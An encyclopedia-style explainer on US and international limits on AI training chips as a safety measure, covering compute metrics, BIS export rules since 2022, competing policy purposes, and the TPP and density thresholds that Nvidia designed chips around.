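# Limits on the Export and Distribution of AI Training Chips as a Safety Regulation

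## AI chips and why governments limit who can buy them

Limits on the export of AI chips are government rules about who may buy the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States introduced the first of its current rules in October 2022, mainly to hold back its rival China, and has rewritten them several times since. People who work on AI safety became interested in these limits for a different reason. If only a few companies and states can get the chips, only a few can train a model capable of serious harm, and those few are easier to monitor.

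### What the chips do in a training run

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. The developer repeatedly feeds text, images or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and AI chips are processors built to do many of these calculations at the same time. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. To train a large model, a developer links thousands of chips with fast cables and runs them for weeks or months. The same kinds of chips later run the finished model for its users. *AI Chip Users*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, tracks how each company divides its chips between these two uses.

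The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on real numbers, that it uses. This total depends on the model's design, its number of weights, the volume of data, how often the developer reuses that data, and the training method (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Epoch AI estimated that the largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip can do at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single chip would need about 16,000 years for that run. A hundred thousand chips would need two months, and longer in practice, because chips in a big cluster spend some time waiting for data. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute (computing power) used in frontier language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since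 2020, so a larger run has very probably taken place by now.

Lawmakers also use FLOP to set regulatory thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as a systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and its developer has extra duties (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. No publicly known model had reached that threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

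Another unit, the H100-equivalent, allows chips of different makes to be counted together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100. It also converts Huawei's 2025 production of Ascend 910C chips, for which its best estimate is roughly 600,000, into about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI opened its sales database, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

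These figures come from specification sheets. The H100-equivalent doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, which also affect how well a fleet trains a model. US law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation.

### Why chips are the point of control

Sastry and colleagues wrote what is still the standard case for regulating AI through chips. Their paper has nineteen authors, several of them then at OpenAI. They disagreed about which policies would be desirable, but all held that chips are easier for a government to control than anything else that goes into an AI model.

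The case for limiting chip sales starts from the large number of chips needed to train leading AI models. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern called a scaling law. Developers have therefore spent more on compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Together, these rates imply that spending on compute for a leading training run rose nearly threefold a year. Better chips alone could not have supplied the added compute, so developers had to buy many more of them.

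Training the most capable general models takes a large number of chips, but not every dangerous model needs so many. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That is a thousandth of the general threshold, and a training run of that size doesn't need a large number of chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls will miss such narrow models.

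Chips in such numbers are also hard to hide. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s at Amazon, which draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Its building needs permits, power lines and a lot of land. Only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. A regulator can also count the chips and check their performance, which nobody can do for a research team's talent. However, most large data centres hold ordinary servers, satellite images don't show which ones train AI, and a determined state could build underground.

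A seller can also refuse to hand over a chip, and while one user occupies it, nobody else can use the same capacity. Algorithms and trained models, by contrast, can be copied for almost nothing once someone has published or stolen them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. They also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who argued in 2023 that AI is far harder to put under arms control than nuclear weapons because it is digital, while the parts of a nuclear weapon can be counted. Supporters of chip controls reply that even though a model is digital, the hardware used to train it is physical.

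Refusing to sell AI chips to a buyer would achieve little if the buyer could easily get them elsewhere, but for now there are few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A government with power over a few firms can therefore affect most of the world's supply.

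The law handles most products by punishing harmful uses, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to regulate AI chips as well. First, training takes thousands of chips, but a single copy of the finished model may run on a few dozen, so a regulator could never find every copy, especially the stolen ones. Second, some harms do not depend on how widely people use the model, since one user who gets a workable design for a pathogen can pass it to everyone else.

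The argument is good but incomplete, and its gaps matter to anyone writing the rules. A buyer who is refused a chip can still rent the same chip over a network (remote access), and most AI development runs on rented chips. Ansari adds that export controls rely on, but do not provide, ways to check who uses a chip after the sale, detect when it has been transferred to a third country, and stop buyers from stockpiling weaker chips instead.

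Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than twenty times a month. Better algorithms further reduce the computation needed. Chip limits can plausibly keep a country or company some distance behind the frontier, but they are much less likely to permanently prevent it from reaching any particular level of ability.

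### How an export control works

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of export-controlled goods and gives each entry a code. AI chips above certain performance limits come under 3A090, and the computers and circuit boards that contain them under 4A090. Listed goods can still be exported, but some sales need an export licence, which is the government's permission for a particular shipment, buyer or use. BIS often announces in advance whether it is likely to grant a licence. Under a "presumption of approval" the applicant can expect to receive one, while under a "presumption of denial" the licence requirement comes close to a prohibition.

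Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on where the chip is going. The strictest chip rules apply to "restricted countries", here meaning Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A licence requirement can also depend on whether the buyer is on BIS's Entity List of named organisations, or on what the buyer plans to do with the chip.

The licence requirement still applies after a chip's first sale. If a distributor in Malaysia lawfully buys servers containing H100s and then sends them to a customer in China, that is a re-export, and the distributor needs a US licence just as an exporter in California would. Some transfers within a single country also need one. Several of the rules depend on what the seller knows, and the law firm Cleary points out that "knowledge" includes having reason to know, so not asking does not protect a seller. Diversion occurs when a lawfully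 sold chip reaches a forbidden buyer or country.

A rule about goods leaving the United States would miss most AI chips, because the factories are in Taiwan. Two other rules extend US controls to goods made abroad. The foreign direct product rule covers an item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The *de minimis* rule covers a foreign product if more than a set share of its content is controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule has become very broad. Cleary reports that in December 2024 BIS told companies to presume that any integrated circuit had passed through at least one American tool of the relevant kind. The version of the rule for AI chips at first covered only certain destinations, but since January 2025 it has covered the whole world.

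The United States is regulating trade between foreigners, and its ability to do so depends on their need for American technology. A chip factory that could operate without American tools and software would have much less reason to comply.

### The American rules since 2022

The rules have mostly tightened, with one large reversal and some wavering over what China may buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days. Four months later, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. Most of it stayed on the books until BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

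The US government has wavered over two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. According to the Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), it began requiring a licence in April 2025 to export the H20, a less powerful model made for the Chinese market, and AMD's equivalent, and by October had approved exports only in limited quantities. Then in December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

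Congress is close to writing some limits into statute. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The AI Overwatch Act covers chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act covers the tracking of exported chips, and the Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. The House narrowly passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026, *US House passes defense authorization bill*). The Senate's version stalled, but negotiators moved on to a joint text. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the three measures, according to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg.

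As of 5 December 2026, the defence bill has not passed. Senators were still pressing that day for the removal of unrelated provisions on Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Both chambers must approve the joint text and the president must sign it, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* explained in July. The bill will probably pass, since Congress has passed it every year for half a century. It is less clear how long the Overwatch Act's ban on the most advanced chips would last. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, whereas Eastland, writing a few days later, says it lasts at least 18 months.

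| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues its first rules on advanced AI chips for China | Cleary |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS issues a second set of chip rules | Cleary |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme | Morrison Foerster |
| April 2025 | New controls stop sales of chips made for China, including Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 | You and colleagues |
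| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| By October 2025 | The government has approved H20 exports to China in limited quantities | Institute for Progress |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | Lau and colleagues |
| 19 November 2026 | A rule on remote access takes effect and withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
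| 3 December 2026 | Three chip bills get the last approval needed to join the defence bill, which has not yet passed | Eastland |

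## Choosing the purpose of the limits

People who call chip limits a safety measure have at least four purposes in mind. One is to keep a rival state behind, so that the leading country can be careful without losing its lead. Another is to stop dangerous capability from spreading to many actors, including terrorists and careless developers. A third is to use chips as leverage by selling only to buyers who accept safety standards. A fourth is to enable governments to stop large training runs everywhere.

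Who should be denied chips depends on which of these purposes the limits serve. A government that wants to keep China behind would refuse to sell to a Chinese company even if it had excellent safeguards. A government worried about the spread of dangerous capability might sell to that company, provided the government could keep track of the chips. A government seeking leverage would offer the sale as a reward for the safeguards. Under a worldwide halt, the company would face the same limits as one in California.

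### Keeping a rival behind

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models in some respects and at lower cost. This raised doubts about whether the American chip controls were worth keeping. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading American AI developer Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more than ever.

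Amodei guessed that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold a year. Companies then spend the savings on more capable models, so they keep needing more chips. He expected that AI better than almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. He argued that if China had them too, it could probably direct more talent and money to military uses than the United States would and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. If China did not have them, the United States and its allies would be ahead for a time, and perhaps for much longer because AI systems can help build better ones.

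By this reasoning, the limits should be judged by how many chips China has, so a good Chinese model doesn't show that they have failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and Amodei doubts that anyone designed the controls to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands. It is possible to hide a billion dollars' worth of trade, but much harder to hide a hundred billion. He also says that the goal is to prevent military dominance, and that people in China should share in AI's benefits for science and medicine. However, the same chips serve military and civilian uses, so a limit strict enough to hold back the army will probably also hold back Chinese laboratories and hospitals somewhat.

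Amodei's essay is about who leads, and does not argue that the leader would use the lead to be careful. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, comes closer to that argument, which *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises. Alexander puts the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the cost of safety rules at no more than 1–2% of the cost of training, which would shrink the lead to about 9.8-fold. Chip exports matter far more, since they could reduce the advantage from thirtyfold to 1.7-fold. If this is roughly right, a country that keeps its chips at home would lose little of its lead by testing its models properly.

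A pause needs a much longer lead than testing does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A chip limit also does not oblige the leader to slow down. A Chatham House comment carried by WiredGov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), describes the aim of American policy as slowing China and giving the United States more time to advance its own AI. The United States would have to decide separately whether to use any of that time for caution. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that a race creates pressure to build superintelligence before anyone can adequately control it.

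Some supporters of the limits see the lead mainly as bargaining power. They argue that China has little reason to join a mutual pause while it expects to do well in a race. That seems plausible, but the limits can work as a bargaining offer only if China knows what it must do to get them lifted.

### Stopping the spread of dangerous capability

Some people want to limit who can get chips because deterrence may not work against terrorist groups. Large states can threaten to retaliate against each other, and each has a great deal to lose. A terrorist group has less to lose and is harder to find, so governments have to keep the means of an attack out of its reach. They want governments to treat advanced chips somewhat as they treat enriched uranium, by recording where the chips are and preventing smuggling.

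If the limits are meant to keep chips away from groups that neither Washington nor Beijing can deter, China is a possible partner, because both governments would gain. The United States similarly benefits when Russia, its rival, keeps track of its uranium. Limits with this purpose might allow a recorded sale to a large Chinese data centre but forbid an unrecorded sale in a friendly country.

It is doubtful that chip limits would do much against small groups. Cost already keeps such groups from training the most capable models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, far more than a start-up or a university could pay for. Small groups are more likely to pose a danger with models somewhat behind the frontier, which quickly become cheaper to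 train. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run that occupies 10,000 chips today would need fewer than 400 of the same chips three years later. A group can also skip training altogether by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Advocates of this purpose accept that chip limits are only part of the answer and also want developers to guard their models against theft and build safeguards into them.

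Chip limits are better suited to stopping a careless, well-funded developer, which could otherwise buy a large cluster openly. But someone then has to decide which developers are careless. A government could trust its allies and distrust everyone else, but that would closely resemble the rivalry list. Or it could set standards and check whether buyers meet them.

### Using chips as leverage for safety standards

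Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, prefers to use the limits to enforce standards. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, which borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found to comply with its safeguards.

His case rests on how badly countries want the chips. New generations arrive so quickly that a buyer must keep buying to stay near the frontier, and so cannot stock up once and then ignore the rules. States that regulate their own AI companies would also have a reason to join, because they would not want another country to attract those companies as a "compute haven", much as a tax haven attracts money. The agreement could start with few members because the makers of advanced chips and of the equipment for them are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands,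 Japan and South Korea. Many steps of production depend on between one and three companies, whereas each type of item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Access to chips would depend on conduct, which is awkward for Washington because friendly states could lose it. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might be denied chips because they lacked effective rules for frontier AI. He would also let governments withhold large concentrations of chips from their own companies if those companies refused oversight. A state that came into compliance could regain access, which Belfield considers an advantage over the 2024 controls, under which China could not buy advanced chips at all.

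Belfield thinks, though, that the certifying agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese anger at the existing controls and fear of espionage. If China has no realistic way to win certification, an agreement meant to reward safety would in practice keep a rival behind. Belfield also concedes that denied states would have more reason to smuggle chips or make their own, and that many would resent a world divided into states that may have the technology and states that may not.

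Using the limits as leverage also requires having something to offer. If Congress banned exports of the most advanced chips to China outright, as the AI Overwatch Act would, China could not gain access to them by improving its safety practices while the ban lasted.

### Keeping the ability to halt training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human aims, and that a failure anywhere would endanger people everywhere. They therefore conclude that all countries have to stop, and that a lead for the safest country would not be enough.

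They want to act through chips partly because of timing. Like Sastry and colleagues, they would rather prevent a dangerous training run than try to control the finished model wherever it runs. Waiting also lets more chips spread to places that nobody monitors. They point out that the danger during a halt comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, because a hidden stock large enough for one dangerous run remains large enough however many other chips the world makes. This is their reply to people who would track only new chips on the grounds that these will soon outnumber the old ones.

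Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and keeps all but small groups of chips in monitored facilities. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times that much computation. Export controls would apply mainly to countries outside the coalition. Members, including American companies, could still use chips to run existing models but not to train larger ones.

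The paper acknowledges that a halt would have serious drawbacks. Humanity would forgo useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the halt might have to last decades. The paper also acknowledges that no government is ready to agree to one. But a government that does not want a halt now may still want to keep the option, and this would already affect which chip sales it allows. It might approve a shipment to a monitored data centre in Shanghai and object to a shipment to an unmonitored one in Texas.

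### The case for selling widely

Nvidia and some American officials think that selling American chips widely would do more for security than refusing to sell them. Nvidia has money at stake, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

The effect of the limits depends on what refused customers do next. Developers write software for the chips they have, and moving it to another make takes work. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, they have a strong reason to make their systems run on Huawei's chips. Huawei then gets their money and learns from their complaints, and may later sell the improved product around the world. American firms lose revenue that would have paid for research. The US government also loses influence, since it cannot threaten to cut off a customer that no longer buys American, and it cannot attach a location check or any other condition to a chip that Huawei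 sells. Countries that have not chosen a side may also turn to Chinese suppliers if American rules are too burdensome.

Much of this is compatible with using chips as leverage. In both cases the United States has power over a buyer only while the buyer depends on American chips. Belfield would use that dependence to demand safety standards, while advocates of wide sale mostly want to preserve it.

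The effect of selling Nvidia chips to China depends mainly on whether Huawei lacks customers or factories. If it lacks customers, the sales would take business away from it and slow its progress. If it already sells everything it can make, they would simply add to China's total supply of chips. The evidence favours the second possibility, at least for now. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Huawei's chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's, and that China might be unable to make enough of them even for its own needs. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia, and rejects the remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China is "nanoseconds behind".

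By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers than Huawei's estimated output of the Ascend 910C for all of 2025. None had shipped by then, so the approvals had not tested whether American chips would hold Huawei back. The argument for wide sale is stronger over a decade than over two years, because Huawei's production may grow and habits formed now may last. Someone who expects the most dangerous systems within a few years, as Amodei does, will give that argument less weight.

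### National security and AI safety

American law states the purpose of the controls more broadly than any of these advocates do. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) traces the authority for them to the Export Control Reform Act, which covers dual-use technologies, meaning civilian ones that also have military uses. Commercial AI qualifies because it can improve weapons systems. When BIS (2026) announced its remote access rule on 15 November, it said that the United States wanted to promote worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. The announcement combines the case for selling widely with the case for denial, but does not mention accidents, loss of control or the safety practices of buyers.

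National security can include some AI safety concerns, such as a terrorist using a model to make a weapon. But export controls apply to goods that leave the country or move between foreigners, so they cannot stop a careless company in California from buying chips at home. A government that wanted to stop the spread of dangerous capability, enforce standards or prepare for a halt would also need domestic rules. Only the aim of keeping a rival behind could be pursued largely through export law.

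A purpose as broad as national security also sets few limits on the controls. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that American officials began with a narrow set of critical technologies and have gradually extended the controls to large parts of the semiconductor and computing industries. *Export Control as National Security Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the more fundamental objection that the phrase "national security" has more to do with maintaining and expanding state power than with people's safety.

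Zilan Qian raised a related objection on AI safety grounds in the essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to the reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Qian holds that export controls and AI safety are different things and that Americans who confuse them hurt the cause of safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls, or assumed these people would support it. The reply also attributes to her side the view that if the controls antagonise China, it will be less willing to take American advice on safety.

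Those who make this reply agree that the researchers blundered but explain the mistake differently. The researchers reason that everyone wants to reduce existential risk, that the spread of AI increases this risk and that export controls reduce the spread, so everyone should support the controls. They overlook who gets to keep the chips. People in Beijing and Washington can agree that powerful AI is safer in fewer hands and still disagree about whose. On this account, the controls are political but still reduce the risk. They also don't rule out cooperation, since the organisations that talk to Chinese developers about safety usually don't design the controls.

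Evidence from China supports both sides. Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, observes that American policymakers increasingly see technological competition with China as a matter of national security. An article from Tsinghua CISS, the security research centre in Beijing where Xiao is deputy director, calls AI safety one of the few areas where constructive engagement is still possible. That supports Qian's worry, because careless use of the label "safety" could destroy its value in these conversations. On the other hand, AI Frontiers, in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), found that Chinese technology media received Western writing on AI risk surprisingly well. An influential account on the messaging service WeChat warmly and faithfully summarised an essay by Amodei, one of the best-known supporters of chip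 controls. Such readers can evidently take a warning seriously even when its author opposes selling chips to China, though they are not the Chinese government.

Whether chip limits should be called "AI safety" depends on their purpose. The label fits best where the rules would also bind the country that writes them, as Belfield's standards and the proposed halt would. It fits a policy of keeping China behind only if the country ahead uses some of its lead to take precautions, which the American rules do not require.

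The purpose of the limits also affects whether Chinese companies should be allowed to rent chips. The reply to Qian concedes that blocking these companies from building frontier models may hamper engagement unnecessarily. It suggests that the United States sell China no chips but let Chinese companies rent them widely, with monitoring for dangerous work. This is a reasonable compromise for someone mainly concerned about the spread of chips, because the owner of the data centre can still cut the user off. For a government trying to keep China behind, however, remote access through data centres in third countries is a way around the existing restrictions, and the November 2026 rule treats it as such.

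| Purpose | Who goes without chips | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a rival behind | China and other rival states, however careful their developers | China's compute stays far below that of the United States and its allies, and the leader uses some of the lead for precautions |
| Stop dangerous capability from spreading | Terrorists, careless developers and buyers whose chips nobody can track, in any country | Governments know where large numbers of chips are, and few reach such buyers |
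| Use chips as leverage | States and companies that do not meet agreed safety standards | Buyers adopt the standards and keep or regain access |
| Keep the ability to halt training | States outside the agreement; members keep chips only under monitoring | Governments can stop every large training run and would notice if one continued |
| Sell widely | Only buyers who pose a specific threat | Most of the world depends on American chips, and Chinese chipmakers win few customers |

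## Defining which chips are covered

An export rule has to describe the chips it covers in terms that a seller and an enforcement officer can check. BIS sets limits on measurable properties, such as arithmetic speed, because a manufacturer could soon evade a list of model names by selling nearly the same chip under a new name. Manufacturers can still design chips to fall just below the limits, as Nvidia has done repeatedly.

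### The two measures

The formulas are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of October 2023. Total processing performance is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip can do per second at its theoretical peak. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

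An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's score from depending on which precision the seller quotes. If the results differ across precisions, the highest one counts. Manufacturers also advertise higher speeds for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros, but BIS counts only the dense speed. BIS spelled all this out in 2023 because companies had complained that the 2022 text allowed several ways of calculating the score.

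The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100's silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Only silicon made with non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older, planar process.

| Rule | A chip is covered if it has |
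|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of at least 4,800 **and** a data transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second |
| October 2023, upper tier (3A090.a) | TPP of at least 4,800; **or** TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| October 2023, lower tier (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92; **or** TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

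Sellers needed a licence to export upper-tier chips to China, and BIS would probably refuse it. A seller of lower-tier data-centre chips could instead notify BIS and ship them if the government did not object within 25 days, provided the buyer was not military.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The 2022 limit on data transfer was sensible because chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and a slow link leaves them idle. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit as 600 gigabytes per second, added over all of a chip's connections except those to its memory. Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, the A100, had exactly that transfer speed and a TPP of about 5,000, so the rule only just covered it.

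A chip was covered only if it exceeded the limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one. It sold China the A800, an A100 with links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, an H100 with links cut to the same speed. Both did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and rewrote its software to make up for the slower links, so a limit on links alone evidently did not stop a skilled developer.

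In October 2023 BIS dropped the link limit and added a density measure, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The A800 and H800 were now covered on TPP alone. The density measure addresses a different workaround, which is splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. Suppose a manufacturer cut an H100 into four chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, but a buyer could link four of them and recover most of the H100's performance. Each would still fall in the upper tier because its density would be about 19. To avoid coverage on TPP alone, the manufacturer would have to keep each chip below 1,600, and the buyer would need about ten of them to replace one H100.

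Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but does only about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. The lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of that density, about 30 above the H20's. The alternative test starts at a TPP of 1,600 but requires a density of 3.2, so it doesn't cover the H20 either. A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H100, and would pay for seven large pieces of silicon. The 2023 rule thus did much more than the 2022 rule to slow training on the chips that Nvidia could still sell.

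The table gives approximate values from Nvidia's published specifications. Speeds are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

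### Memory bandwidth

The last column of the table shows memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. The 2023 rule did not account for it, and the H20 has more of it than the H100.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is producing text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. With a single user, the chip does only about two operations per weight. An H100 can read about 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights a second, so it does about 3.3 trillion operations a second, a third of one percent of its maximum. A company can serve many users at once and reuse each weight for all of them, but it would need about 300 at a time to keep the arithmetic units fully busy, and the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. When memory limits the work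 in this way, an H20 can be around 20% faster than an H100.

In 2022 and 2023, memory bandwidth was easier to treat as a side issue because the rules were mainly aimed at training. Developers now rely on models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, and on training methods in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the results. Both require generating a lot of text, so memory bandwidth affects training as well as use.

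In December 2024 BIS created a separate entry for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips use. According to Cleary, the entry covers any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and BIS said that every stack then in production exceeded this. The rule targeted memory sold separately, which a Chinese company could attach to its own processors. Memory already packaged with a processor came under the processor's limits, so the H20 remained exportable. When BIS began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, it also required them for other chips that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth.

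Under the January 2026 terms for H200-class chips, BIS would consider applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its TPP was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 comfortably meets both conditions, while Nvidia's B300, its top data-centre chip of 2025, meets neither. Requiring both is a better design than the 2022 rule, under which a chip escaped control if it was below either of its limits, so a chipmaker could cut one property and leave the other high. However, the 2026 limits are high enough that a chip with more than six times the TPP of the H20 can qualify.

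### How large a gap the thresholds leave

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the best chip Nvidia made and the best it could sell to China. They applied each set of export rules to 102 Nvidia data-centre processors released from the mid-2000s to 2025, using specifications taken mostly from Nvidia's documents.

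The best chip in the data, the B300, does 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which makes its TPP 56,000. Under the stricter rules, the gap is 23.6 times, measured against the H20. The paper labels these the 2025 regulations, but the TPP and density limits date from October 2023. With the H200 approved for sale, the gap falls to 3.54 times. The 2022 rule would have left the same gap, since the H800 has the same TPP as the H200. Buyers also care about cost, and the B300's TPP per dollar is 5.16 times the H20's and 2.57 times the H200's.

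The figure of 23.6 probably overstates the practical difference. The B300 is about three times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic as at 8-bit, while most chips would be only twice as fast. At 8 bits its TPP is 36,000, and its lead shrinks to about 15 times the H20's TPP and 2.3 times the H200's. A developer who trains in 8-bit numbers would see gaps closer to these. The comparison also uses theoretical peaks for single chips and leaves out memory, where the H20 is strong. Someone allowed to buy H20s without limit could make up for their weakness by buying more, but would spend more money and use more electricity.

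According to the paper, the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. As this gap widens, memory will limit the speed of more tasks, and TPP will become a worse guide to what a chip can do.

### Gaming chips

Gaming chips do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips and often have a high performance density, so a rule based only on performance would cover many of them. BIS excluded chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

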